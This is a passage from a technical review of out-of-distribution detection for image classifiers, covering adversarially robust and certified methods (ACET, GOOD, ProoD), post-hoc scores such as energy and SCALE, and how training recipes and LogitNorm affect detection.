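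The loss can serve two aims. In ordinary adversarial training, x is an ID image and the loss rewards the correct label, so that the network still classifies a slightly altered cat as a cat. For OOD detection, x is an outlier, such as a chimpanzee when the network has no chimpanzee class, and the loss rewards low confidence even after the image is slightly altered. A network can achieve either aim without the other. Meinke and colleagues pursue only the second, partly because pursuing the first is known to reduce accuracy.

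### Why confidence rises far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, gave the main theoretical argument for this line of work. It concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, t) for an input t. Most image classifiers of the time were of this kind. The argument has four steps:

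1. Each unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, in which case it passes its input through unchanged. As long as no unit switches, every logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant.
2. There are finitely many patterns of on and off, so the space of inputs divides into finitely many regions, each with its own linear formula. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line between two points of a region never leaves it.
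3. Multiply an input x by a growing number α. The point αx moves outward along a straight line. It can't return to a convex region after leaving it, so it must eventually enter a last region and stay there.
4. In that region the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k holds the region's weights for the class. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of every other class by an amount that grows with α. Softmax depends only on these differences, so the probability of that class approaches 1.

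The theorem holds for almost every direction x, provided that no two classes have identical weights v_k within a region. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie exactly.

An example with one input and two classes shows how mild this condition is. Let class A have training points near x = 2 and class B near x = −2, with logits f_A = max(0, x) and f_B = max(0, −x). For x > 0, A's logit exceeds B's by x, so A's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This is 88% at x = 2, among the training points, and 99.995% at x = 10, where there is no training data.

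A network with more units can bend this line. Suppose that

f_A = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 3) + max(0, x − 6)

This logit rises to 3, returns to zero at x = 6 and stays there, so both classes have a probability of 50% from that point on. This is the behaviour we want, but it depends on the slopes 1, −2 and 1 cancelling exactly. If the last slope is 1.01, A's lead beyond 6 is 0.01x − 0.06, which reaches 10 at x = 1,006, and the network is 99.995% confident again. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine ordinary training producing an exact cancellation everywhere, and they know of no way to enforce one.

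Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the logits by T only means that an input must be about T times as far away to get the same confidence. The problem comes from this type of network, and not all classifiers have it. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network's class probabilities approach equality far from the training data, because its logits are sums of bumps that are centred on the training points and fade with distance.

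The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because colour values must stay between 0 and 1, so a valid image can't be scaled up without limit. To test whether valid images can cause the same problem, they scaled up random noise until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then forced the values back into the valid range. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images. Valid images can therefore cause the same problem, but these images are extreme. A photograph of an unknown animal has the same range of colours as a training picture and isn't "far away" in the theorem's sense, so the theorem is a poor explanation of failures on near-OOD inputs.

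### Lowering the highest confidence nearby

Hein and colleagues conclude that only a change of architecture can remove the problem entirely. For images, they propose to reduce it through training, with a method called adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET). Its loss is

E_in[−log p_y(x)] + λ · E_noise[ max over ‖u − z‖∞ ≤ ε of log max_k p_k(u) ]

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. In the second, z is a noise image, and u is the highest-confidence image found by 40 gradient steps within the ball around z. Training lowers the confidence on u. The noise images are either random pixels or training images with their pixels shuffled. Both kinds are blurred and stretched to full contrast. The radius of 0.3 is large, but the altered noise still looks nothing like a training image.

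Hein and colleagues also trained networks on the noise images without the inner search, a method they call CEDA, to see what the search contributes. The table gives AUROC in percent for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test inputs | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
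| CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| LSUN classrooms | 87.2 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| CIFAR-10 test pictures altered by an attack | 3.4 | 1.4 | 51.2 |

CEDA detects noise perfectly but fails almost completely once the noise is altered. ACET withstands the alteration, even though the test used 200 gradient steps and training used only 40. ACET's classification error was 8.44%, slightly below the 8.87% from ordinary training.

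ACET's loss penalizes high confidence only on noise, and the gains don't extend to photographs of unfamiliar objects, where all three methods perform about equally. On house numbers, ACET does much better than ordinary training, but so does CEDA, so almost all of the improvement comes from training on noise rather than from the worst-case search.

### Measuring the worst case

Ordinary AUROC can't show the difference between CEDA and ACET, so later papers also report a worst-case AUROC. This is the probability that a random ID picture scores higher than the highest-scoring picture in the ball around a random outlier. In the invented example used earlier to explain AUROC, the ID scores were 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.85 and 0.60, and the AUROC was 84%. If small changes can raise the five OOD scores to 0.98, 0.98, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.50, the ID score is higher in only 13 of the 25 pairs, and the worst-case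 AUROC is 52%.

Nobody can compute the highest score in a ball exactly, so researchers bound it from below and above. An attack finds a high-scoring picture, but a better attack might find a higher-scoring one, so the AUROC under attack may be too high. A proof that no picture in the ball exceeds a certain score gives a guaranteed AUROC, which may be too low. If a method has no such proof, its guaranteed AUROC is zero.

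The usual attacks are projected gradient descent, its automated version Auto-PGD, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) warn in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* that results from attacks are particularly unreliable in OOD detection. A network that has learned to give the same output all around an outlier may have a gradient of exactly zero there. A gradient attack then has no direction to follow, and its failure can make a fragile detector look robust.

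### Proving an upper limit on confidence

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, changed the architecture to obtain a proof. Their method, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), adds two density models to the classifier. One estimates how common an input is among ID pictures and the other how common it is among outliers. The final probability of class y is

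p(y|x) = [p(y|x, in) · p(x|in) + (λ/K) · p(x|out)] / [p(x|in) + λ · p(x|out)]

Here p(y|x, in) is the ordinary classifier's softmax output, K is the number of classes and λ is the weight on the outliers. When the outlier density is much larger than the ID density, every class gets a probability close to 1/K. Each density is a sum of Gaussians, and training keeps every outlier Gaussian at least twice as wide as the widest ID Gaussian. Far from all the data, the outlier density is therefore always much larger than the ID density, whatever the ReLU network outputs.

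CCU comes with two bounds. The first covers all inputs beyond a computable distance from the training set, where no class's probability can exceed 1/K by more than a chosen margin. The second covers a ball around any given point. If the ID density is at most b times the outlier density throughout the ball, the confidence there is at most

(1 + Kb/λ) / [K(1 + b/λ)]

With ten classes and λ = 1, a ratio b of 0.01 gives a limit of 10.9%, close to the minimum of 10%. If the two densities may be equal, the limit is 55%.

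For each of 200 noise images, Meinke and Hein found the largest ball in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1 times uniform confidence, then attacked other CIFAR-10 detectors within the same balls. MSP, ODIN and Outlier Exposure all had an AUROC of 0.0%, Lee and colleagues' GAN method had 25.3%, ACET had 99.9% and CCU had 100%. CCU was bound to score best because the balls were chosen using its own guarantee, but the four low scores are still informative. CCU's error rate was 5.8%, against 5.6% for the ordinary network. Its AUROC on unattacked CIFAR-100 images was 94.2%, against 95.3% for Outlier Exposure.

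Gaussian bumps describe photographs badly, however, so the bounds are not useful near real pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues developed GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection) to provide guarantees there too. It uses interval bound propagation, which carries ranges of possible values through the network instead of a single picture. The method starts with the range from x − ε to x + ε for every pixel x, then calculates ranges for each layer in turn. For example, suppose a unit computes max(0, 2a − 3b + 1), where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its largest possible value is 1.2 − 0.3 + 1 = 1.9, and its smallest is 0.8 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.9.

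The method ends with an upper limit on how far any class's logit can exceed any other's. If there are ten classes and that limit is 1, the confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9e^(−1)), or 23%, anywhere in the ball. GOOD trains the network to lower this limit around each outlier. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that no picture within 0.01 of one chimpanzee photograph can get a confidence above 22.7% from their CIFAR-10 network.

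The ranges are often too wide because a and b may depend on the same pixels and so be unable to reach their extremes at the same time. The excess width builds up from layer to layer, so GOOD needs fairly shallow networks. The table compares such networks trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set and ε = 0.01. All figures are percentages.

| Training | ID accuracy | Clean AUROC | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
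|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1 | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 90.7 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0 |
| ACET | 89.3 | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0 |
| CCU | 91.6 | 93.0 | 23.3 | 0 |
| GOOD, easiest 80% of outliers | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD, all outliers | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

For this comparison ACET used web photographs as outliers in place of noise, which explains its much better clean result on CIFAR-100.

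GOOD is the only one of these methods that provides guarantees, but they lower its clean AUROC. Training for a bound on every outlier reduces clean AUROC to 70.0%, far below that of an ordinary network. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the drop to their outlier set, a web collection that still contains pictures of CIFAR-10's own classes. The network can guarantee low confidence on those pictures only by becoming less confident on real CIFAR-10 pictures. They therefore apply the worst-case loss to only the easiest 80% of outliers in each batch and a loss without the worst case to the rest, which raises clean AUROC to 85.6%.

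GOOD's guaranteed AUROC of 42.3% is lower than the 50% worst-case AUROC of a detector that assigns scores at random, since changing the picture can't affect random scores. GOOD's result is still useful because the same network reaches 85.6% on unaltered pictures, but the protection is weak. It is much stronger when the in-distribution and OOD pictures differ clearly. With SVHN as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, GOOD has a clean AUROC of 99.7% and a guaranteed AUROC of 98.1% at three times the radius, with no loss of accuracy.

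### Harder outliers, and a second look at ACET

Other methods train against attacks without attempting a proof. *ATOM* (2020), short for adversarial training with informative outlier mining, builds on the observation that most images in a large outlier collection are too easy for the network to learn much from. It selects the outliers closest to the boundary between ID and OOD and perturbs them during training, aiming to leave a margin around the boundary so that a small change can't move an outlier across it.

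RATIO, introduced in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020), combines both aims of adversarial training. It searches for the worst change to each ID picture and each outlier, and trains the network to give the correct label for the altered ID pictures and uniform probabilities for the altered outliers. It limits the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. Adding the outliers can also improve accuracy on ID pictures, both altered and unaltered. The paper's explanation is that training on altered outliers stops irrelevant features from influencing the network's confidence anywhere. ACET's results support this, since an ACET network classified 52.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack without ever training on altered ID pictures.

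These methods depend on attacks both to train the network and to evaluate it. Meinke and colleagues retrained ACET and ATOM with the original code, tested them with a stronger set of attacks, and found both far less robust than their published results suggested. The developers' released networks did even worse. The table shows results in percent on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the OOD set, including those for ProoD, Meinke and colleagues' own method.

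| Training | ID accuracy | Clean AUROC | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 93.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.9 | 97.3 | 0.0 | 0 |
| ACET | 93.4 | 99.3 | 4.6 | 0 |
| ATOM | 93.6 | 94.4 | 24.1 | 0 |
| GOOD, easiest 80% of outliers | 87.4 | 90.8 | 76.8 | 43.4 |
| ProoD | 95.0 | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 |

On the CIFAR-100 images from the previous table, Meinke and colleagues measured an AUROC under attack of 4.0% for ACET, while Bitterwolf and colleagues had measured 74.5%. The two papers used different networks, training outliers and attacks, so we can't say how much each contributed to the gap. Meinke and colleagues also report that ACET and ATOM give inconsistent results, and that some training runs produce almost no robustness. When trained on CIFAR-100, ATOM reached an AUROC of 67.0% under attack on SVHN, but its accuracy was 68.3%, compared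 with 77.4% for ordinary training.

The best practical argument for proofs is that no future attack can push a guaranteed AUROC down. ACET's 74.5% did not hold up once someone changed the training set-up and attacked harder.

### A guarantee without losing accuracy

The table also shows GOOD's main weakness. Its accuracy matched that of an ordinary network of the same shallow design, but the standard deeper network in this table is 7.6 points better. ProoD avoids this by dividing the work between two networks. A small discriminator estimates the probability p(in|x) that the picture is ID, and a normal deep classifier, trained with Outlier Exposure, assigns the class. Their outputs combine as

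p(y|x) = p(y|x, in) · p(in|x) + (1/K) · [1 − p(in|x)]

The classifier's probability p(y|x, in) is at most 1, so the final confidence is at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · p(in|x), however badly an attack misleads the classifier. Therefore, only the discriminator needs interval bounds, and its single output is much easier to bound than a classifier's ten or a hundred logits. If the bounds show that p(in|x) stays below 0.2 throughout a ball, the confidence of a ten-class network stays below 28% there.

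The design also removes the problem in the ReLU theorem. Meinke and colleagues force all the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. The ReLU outputs feeding this layer are never negative, and far from the data at least one of them grows without limit. The discriminator's logit therefore falls without limit, p(in|x) approaches zero, and every class's probability approaches 1/K. The proof needs a condition that held in every case they checked.

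On its own, the discriminator is a mediocre detector, with a clean AUROC of 72.6% in the test above and a guaranteed AUROC of 65.6%. It also tends to underestimate the probability that ID pictures are ID. Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant to its logit before they train the classifier, but the constant weakens the guarantee. They chose 3 for CIFAR-10, which multiplies the odds of being ID by about 20. A limit of 0.2 on p(in|x) becomes 0.83, and the limit on confidence rises from 28% to 85%. The picture may still rank below most ID pictures, and AUROC measures only ranking, but a limit of 85% does not guarantee low confidence.

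ProoD does work at larger scale. On a version of ImageNet with nine types of animal, it was 97.3% accurate, compared with 96.3% for ordinary training. With pictures of cars as the OOD set, its clean AUROC was 99.9% and its guaranteed AUROC 65.7%.

### Does ordinary adversarial training help as a by-product?

In theory, there is little reason to expect ordinary adversarial training, which uses only ID images, to improve outlier detection, even though it makes networks less confident in general. It trains the network to predict the correct label throughout a ball around each ID image. This extends the region of confident answers slightly outward and does not constrain the network's outputs elsewhere.

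Detection depends on ranking outliers below ID inputs by confidence, so lowering confidence on outliers isn't enough. Suppose that in a two-class network the winning logit leads by 6 on a typical ID picture and by 3 on a typical outlier, giving confidences of 99.8% and 95.3%. If adversarial training shrinks the leads to 2 and 1.5, the confidences become 88.1% and 81.8%. The outlier's confidence has dropped, but the leads are now so close that ordinary variation between pictures will often reverse their order.

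The available evidence is mostly unfavourable. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ImageNet networks and found that adversarial training reduced accuracy and compressed the margins between logits. Among the less accurate networks, most of them adversarially trained, OOD detection tended to worsen as accuracy fell.

Meinke and Hein's tests include a deep ensemble of five networks, each trained on slightly perturbed ID pictures. On adversarially perturbed noise images, the CIFAR-10 ensemble had an AUROC of 0.0%, the same as a single ordinary network. On unaltered inputs, its AUROC was slightly higher than the ordinary network's for CIFAR-100 pictures (88.2% against 87.3%) but lower for house numbers (90.3% against 95.8%). Its classification error was also higher, at 6.7% against 5.6%. Averaging five networks normally lowers the error, so the adversarial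 training probably did some harm. The training perturbations came from a single gradient step, and stronger adversarial training might give different results.

Robustness seems to carry over more readily in the other direction, from outliers to ID pictures, as the results of ACET and RATIO suggest.

### What the protection is worth

Most of these methods look unattractive if judged only on clean benchmarks. GOOD and ATOM lose accuracy, and GOOD can also lose clean AUROC. Attacking every batch of outliers during training also takes a lot of compute, and Meinke and colleagues found that ACET and ATOM required too much to run at ImageNet's resolution.

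Clean benchmarks don't measure how well these methods detect outliers under attack. Outlier Exposure and ProoD differ by one point of clean AUROC on SVHN and by 54 points under attack. Meinke and Hein argue that worst-case tests should become standard for this reason. Robustness around outliers also reduces accuracy less than robustness around in-distribution images. Bitterwolf and colleagues compare their network's 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the 71.2% of a network that uses the same interval technique to guarantee that its labels don't change within a slightly smaller radius.

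The reply is good if someone is deliberately altering the inputs. If unfamiliar pictures arrive by accident, nobody has searched for the worst one in each ball, and clean AUROC is closer to what a user will experience. Even against a real attacker, the guarantee covers only small changes around a particular outlier, and an attacker who can submit any picture can try a different one. A working system must also set a threshold, and Meinke and colleagues found that no method, including their own, could guarantee a useful FPR95 on altered outliers.

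Most of these guarantees also don't cover attacks on ID pictures, which can make a detector reject inputs it should accept. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) addresses this problem. It criticises earlier detectors for treating altered ID pictures as OOD, and cites evidence that attacks on both ID and OOD pictures severely reduce detection accuracy. It proposes a form of adversarial training that favours weights around which the loss changes slowly, so that the learned features are less easily disturbed. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) is a later paper on robust detection.

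## The case for scoring an ordinary classifier afterwards

Confidence branches, leave-out ensembles, outlier training and adversarial training all require training or at least fine-tuning a network. Krumpl and colleagues give the usual reasons for preferring post-hoc methods: they avoid costly retraining, keep the network's accuracy on ID pictures, and need no OOD pictures, which by definition nobody has before deployment.

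Many users can only score a classifier after it has been trained. A hospital or a small company, for example, may use a network that another organisation trained at great expense, and may not have access to the original data. It can still apply a post-hoc score, and can replace that score whenever a better one appears.

### Energy

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score that Xia and Bouganis later tested on ensembles. In its general form, the energy of an input is

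E(x) = −T · log Σ exp(z_k / T)

With the temperature T at 1, the sum is the denominator of softmax. Familiar inputs should have low energy, so the confidence score is −E. The formula also gives a simple link to MSP:

log MSP = z_max + E(x)

Familiar inputs tend to have a higher largest logit z_max and a lower energy E. MSP adds the two, so the differences partly cancel.

The next table gives scores for three pictures, using a network whose classes are dog, cat and truck. The dog and the first OOD picture have the same logits as in the ODIN example.

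| Picture | Logits | MSP | Energy score (−E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10, 8, 0 | 0.88 | 10.13 |
| First OOD picture | 6, 3, 3 | 0.91 | 6.09 |
| Second OOD picture | 9.5, 9.5, 9.5 | 0.33 | 10.60 |

MSP again ranks the first OOD picture above the dog. Energy ranks it far below the dog because its logits are lower. But energy ranks the second OOD picture above the dog, even though that picture's logits are evenly matched and don't favor any class. Energy is better than MSP only if unfamiliar pictures usually produce low logits rather than high, evenly matched ones.

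Liu and colleagues give a real example of the first kind of pair. A CIFAR-10 network gave a CIFAR-10 image an MSP of 1.0 and an image of a house number an MSP of 0.99. The two images' energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

Why should ordinary training raise the energy score of familiar pictures? If we treat the logits as free to move, one gradient step raises the true class's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own probability. The energy score then changes in proportion to

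p_y(1 − p_y) − Σ p_k², summed over the wrong classes.

This is positive whenever the true class has a probability between 1/2 and 1, so training tends to raise the score of pictures the network already gets right. The loss doesn't guarantee a higher score, though, because adding ten to every logit of a picture raises its energy score by ten and leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't enforce the alignment that Liu and colleagues describe between energy and the probability density of the inputs.

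On CIFAR-10, the energy score had an average FPR95 of 33.0% with an ordinary WideResNet, 18 points lower than MSP's. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on house numbers and textures, so most of the benefit comes near the threshold that accepts 95% of ID pictures. In the same experiments, fine-tuning the network on outliers, with a loss that raises their energy, cut FPR95 to 3.3%. Anyone with suitable outliers can therefore do much better by fine-tuning the network than by leaving it unchanged.

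### Distance from the training features

The logits come from the last layer of features, which in a ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers. Two pictures can have similar logits but very different features, so some methods measure how far a picture's features lie from those of the training set.

One such score uses the Mahalanobis distance. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, credit it to a 2018 paper by the same four researchers who had proposed training with a GAN a year earlier. If a is the picture's feature vector, the score is

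s(x) = −min over k of (a − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ_k)

where μ_k is the average feature vector of class k in the training set, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary around their class averages.

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 9 and 1 around a class average at (0, 0). Pictures at (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both a Euclidean distance of 3 from the average, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 9/9 = 1 and 9/1 = 9. The second distance is larger because training pictures vary less in that direction.

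Distance also helps with inputs that lie beyond a class, where MSP fails. In the earlier example with classes centred at −2 and +2, an input at +10 had an MSP close to 100%. If each class has a variance of 1, that input's squared distance from the nearer class is 64.

A nearest-neighbour score instead takes the distance from the picture's features to the k-th closest feature vector in the training set. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) points out that Mahalanobis scoring treats the features as a mixture of Gaussians, an assumption the nearest-neighbour score doesn't need. If a class of birds forms two clusters, one in flight and one perched, its average lies in the empty space between them. An OOD picture whose features match that average has a Mahalanobis distance of zero but is far from every training picture.

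### Altered activations

A third group of methods changes the features, also called activations, just before the final layer and then computes the energy score. ReAct caps activations above a threshold. ASH sets the smaller ones to zero and enlarges the rest. SCALE, which Xu and colleagues introduced, multiplies all of them by the same factor:

a' = a · exp(r), where r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the largest ones)

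A percentile p determines which activations count as the largest. The next table shows the formula applied to two invented pictures. Each has ten activations, and the top two count as the largest.

| Picture | Activations | Top two's share | r | Factor exp(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 4, 4, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 | 40% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| OOD | 9, 7, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 80% | 1.25 | 3.5 |

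Both pictures have a total activation of 20, but SCALE enlarges the ID picture's activations far more. ReAct with a cap of 5 also gives the ID picture the higher total, because it reduces the OOD total to 14 and leaves the ID picture unchanged. Both methods depend on OOD pictures having their activation concentrated in a few features.

If that pattern holds, removing small activations hurts detection, because it takes away 60% of the ID picture's total and only 20% of the OOD picture's. Xu and colleagues argue that ASH works because of its scaling and despite its pruning. They prove that the pattern occurs for a range of percentiles if activations follow a Gaussian distribution with negative values set to zero and the ratio of mean to spread is higher for ID pictures.

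SCALE takes only a few lines of code. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it had an AUROC of 81.4% on near-OOD and 96.5% on far-OOD inputs, compared with 76.0% and 85.2% for MSP and 75.9% and 89.5% for energy without scaling.

ReAct and ASH reduced classification accuracy from 76.2% to about 75.5%, while SCALE left it unchanged. A user can avoid the loss by taking the class from the original activations and only the score from the altered ones, which means running the final layer twice.

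More seriously, *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) finds that the pattern SCALE's explanation requires doesn't hold in three of the four main OpenOOD set-ups. In those three, pruning separates ID from OOD pictures better than scaling does over a broad range of percentiles.

Scaling can also fail if a network allows negative activations. When all activations are positive, r is never below 1, but with activations of 3, 2, −1 and −3, the total is 1 and the top two sum to 5, so r is 0.2. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) computes the factor from absolute values instead.

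These methods also weaken the claim that post-hoc scoring needs no guess about future outliers. Xu and colleagues checked their percentile of 85 on a validation set, and the OpenOOD benchmark they followed reserves a separate set of OOD images for such choices. *Ranked Activation Shift* describes ASH and SCALE as relying heavily on auxiliary OOD data. Setting one number still requires far fewer outliers than training on a large collection of them, and the energy score with T = 1 requires none.

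### What each method costs

The next table compares typical versions of the methods. A forward pass runs an image through the network, and a backward pass computes a gradient.

| Method | Additional training | Passes per test picture | Extra storage | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP or energy | None | 1 forward | None | None |
| SCALE | None | 1 forward | One number | OOD pictures for tuning |
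| Mahalanobis | None, but one pass over the training set | 1 forward | Class averages and a covariance matrix | None beyond the training set |
| Nearest neighbour | None, but one pass over the training set | 1 forward, then a search | Features of every training picture | OOD pictures for tuning k |
| Confidence branch | One full run | 1 forward | A small output layer | None for the basic version |
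| Leave-out ensemble, K members | K full runs | 2K forward, K backward | K networks | OOD pictures for tuning |
| Outlier Exposure | About 10 epochs of fine-tuning | 1 forward | None | A large outlier collection |
| ACET | One full run with an attack on every noise picture | 1 forward | None | Generated noise |

Some of these entries cover large differences in storage. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so storing 2,048 features for each takes roughly 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The class averages and covariance matrix for Mahalanobis scoring take about 25 megabytes, a quarter the size of a ResNet-50.

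Fine-tuning on outliers adds little compute to training. Liu and colleagues use 256 outliers for every 128 in-distribution pictures, so ten epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures process 1.5 million pictures, or 15% of the ten million processed in a 200-epoch training run. Finding and cleaning the outliers takes more work than the fine-tuning.

Adversarial training takes far more computation. ACET uses 40 attack steps, and each batch contains as many noise images as training images, so an epoch takes about 42 times as many forward and backward passes as an ordinary one.

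Scoring an ordinary classifier afterwards takes far less compute than ensembles or adversarial training. It saves little over a confidence branch for someone who is about to train a network anyway, because adding the branch takes almost no extra compute. The saving is greatest for users who receive a finished network.

Even those users need some access to the network's internals. A hosted service may return only class probabilities, which are enough to compute MSP but not energy or any score that uses features. Energy depends on the level of the logits, which can't be recovered from the probabilities.

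### Does the original training matter?

Earlier studies found that more accurate classifiers also detect OOD inputs better, which suggested that any accurate network would do if its weights stay fixed. Krumpl and colleagues doubted these results because the studies usually compared different architectures, so a larger network might have improved both accuracy and OOD detection.

They therefore kept the architecture and training images fixed, using 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes, none of them designed for OOD detection. They scored each network with 21 post-hoc detectors on eight OOD sets, which ranged from near-OOD objects to handwritten digits and synthetic patterns.

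Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.38 up to that point and −0.08 above it. Such a weak negative correlation is little evidence of a decline, but it does show that further gains in accuracy don't reliably improve detection.

The differences between recipes are more striking. The table gives each network's classification accuracy and its AUROC averaged over all detectors and OOD sets, both in percent.

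| Training recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial code with zero perturbation | 75.9 | 88.9 |
| Adversarial training, radius 1 | 70.5 | 86.0 |
| Adversarial training, radius 3 | 62.9 | 79.9 |
| Adversarial training, radius 5 | 56.2 | 74.5 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 89.7 |
| RegMixup | 76.7 | 88.1 |
| MixUp | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 79.7 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 74.3 |

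The first row amounts to ordinary training, so it is a fair baseline for the adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training did more harm as the perturbations got larger, and almost none when they were very small. At a radius of 0.05, the average AUROC was still 88.9%.

MixUp blends pairs of training pictures and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one picture into another. Both raised accuracy but lowered AUROC. TorchVision 2, a training recipe that combines such techniques, produced the most accurate of the 56 networks. That network's average AUROC was about the same as that of an adversarially trained network that misclassified 44% of ImageNet pictures.

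Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularization of this kind compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits, so ID and OOD pictures overlap more. Higher accuracy doesn't cause this by itself. AugMix, which combines altered versions of a single picture, improved both accuracy and OOD detection, and RegMixup, which adds blended pictures to ordinary training, did little harm.

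These averages cover 21 detectors, so a user who chooses one good detector may see a smaller loss. The fall at high accuracy was pronounced for SCALE and ReAct but negligible for GRAM, which compares correlations among features in several layers with those seen on training images.

GRAM and fDBD, which measures how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes, were among the most consistent of the good detectors. They lost an average of 1.7 and 2.2 points of AUROC, respectively, compared with their results on the ordinary network. SCALE had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21, but its results varied much more. ASH, SCALE and ReAct did best, or nearly best, on the ordinary network, which is the kind researchers usually use to develop such methods.

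In an analysis of variance, the kind of OOD input accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular pairing of network and detector accounted for 21%, compared with 10% for the network alone and 7% for the detector alone, so it makes little sense to recommend a detector without knowing how the network was trained. Krumpl and colleagues suggest distance-based or statistical scores such as GRAM for heavily regularized networks. For other networks, they suggest testing several detectors on the network itself. Such a test needs OOD examples, so it still requires a guess about future inputs.

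The same experiments also support post-hoc scoring. MSP separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 84.8%, while GRAM was at chance, with 50.0%. On OOD inputs, MSP's AUROC fell from 90.7% when the ID pictures were correctly classified to 67.7% when they were misclassified, but GRAM's stayed at 89.7%. A user can compute both scores on one unchanged network, using MSP to catch mistakes and GRAM to catch unfamiliar inputs. A training-time method that improves one task but worsens the other doesn't give the user that choice.

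All the main results come from ResNet-50s, although Krumpl and colleagues report consistent results from a preliminary test with vision transformers, a newer type of network.

### Training a network to suit the score

If the match between network and score matters, one compromise is to change the training slightly and keep the post-hoc score. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduced LogitNorm, which does this by changing only the loss.

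Ordinary cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the logits are scaled up, even after the network classifies an example correctly. Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Its probability is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Doubling the logits reduces the loss to 0.14, and doubling them again reduces it to 0.02, although the predicted class stays the same. Wei and colleagues found that training increased the length of the logit vector, ‖z‖, for both ID and OOD images.

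LogitNorm removes this incentive by dividing the logits by their length before computing the loss:

L = −log [exp(z_y / (τ‖z‖)) / Σ exp(z_k / (τ‖z‖))]

All three sets of logits in the example now have the same loss, so only their direction matters. The constant τ has to be small. With ten classes and τ at 1, the loss can't fall below 0.80 even for a perfect prediction, which makes training difficult. Wei and colleagues used 0.04 for CIFAR-10, a value they chose using only random noise as outliers.

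At test time, the score uses the original logits, without the division. After ordinary training, a CIFAR-10 network's logits had an average length of 12.8 on ID pictures and 10.9 on house numbers. After training with LogitNorm, the averages were 1.48 and 0.49, a much larger ratio. The loss doesn't reward this difference, because it doesn't depend on logit length. Adding a penalty for long logit vectors to the ordinary loss shortened the logits about equally on both sets of pictures and made detection worse.

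The table gives the average FPR95 in percent over six OOD sets.

| Score | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 49.5 | 15.7 | 79.8 | 58.4 |
| ODIN | 40.3 | 13.0 | 70.7 | 58.1 |
| Energy | 26.8 | 19.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 |

LogitNorm helps every score, but it helps energy least, and after LogitNorm even MSP does better than energy. Accuracy hardly changed.

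However, a network trained with LogitNorm produces raw probabilities that no longer reflect its accuracy. If a ten-class network's logits have a length of 1.48, no class can have a probability above about 35%, yet the network is right about 95% of the time. Expected calibration error on CIFAR-10 rose from 3.2% to 67.0%. Temperature scaling reduces it to 0.4%, slightly lower than for an ordinary network after the same treatment. Temperature scaling doesn't fix LogitNorm's weaker detection of misclassified pictures.

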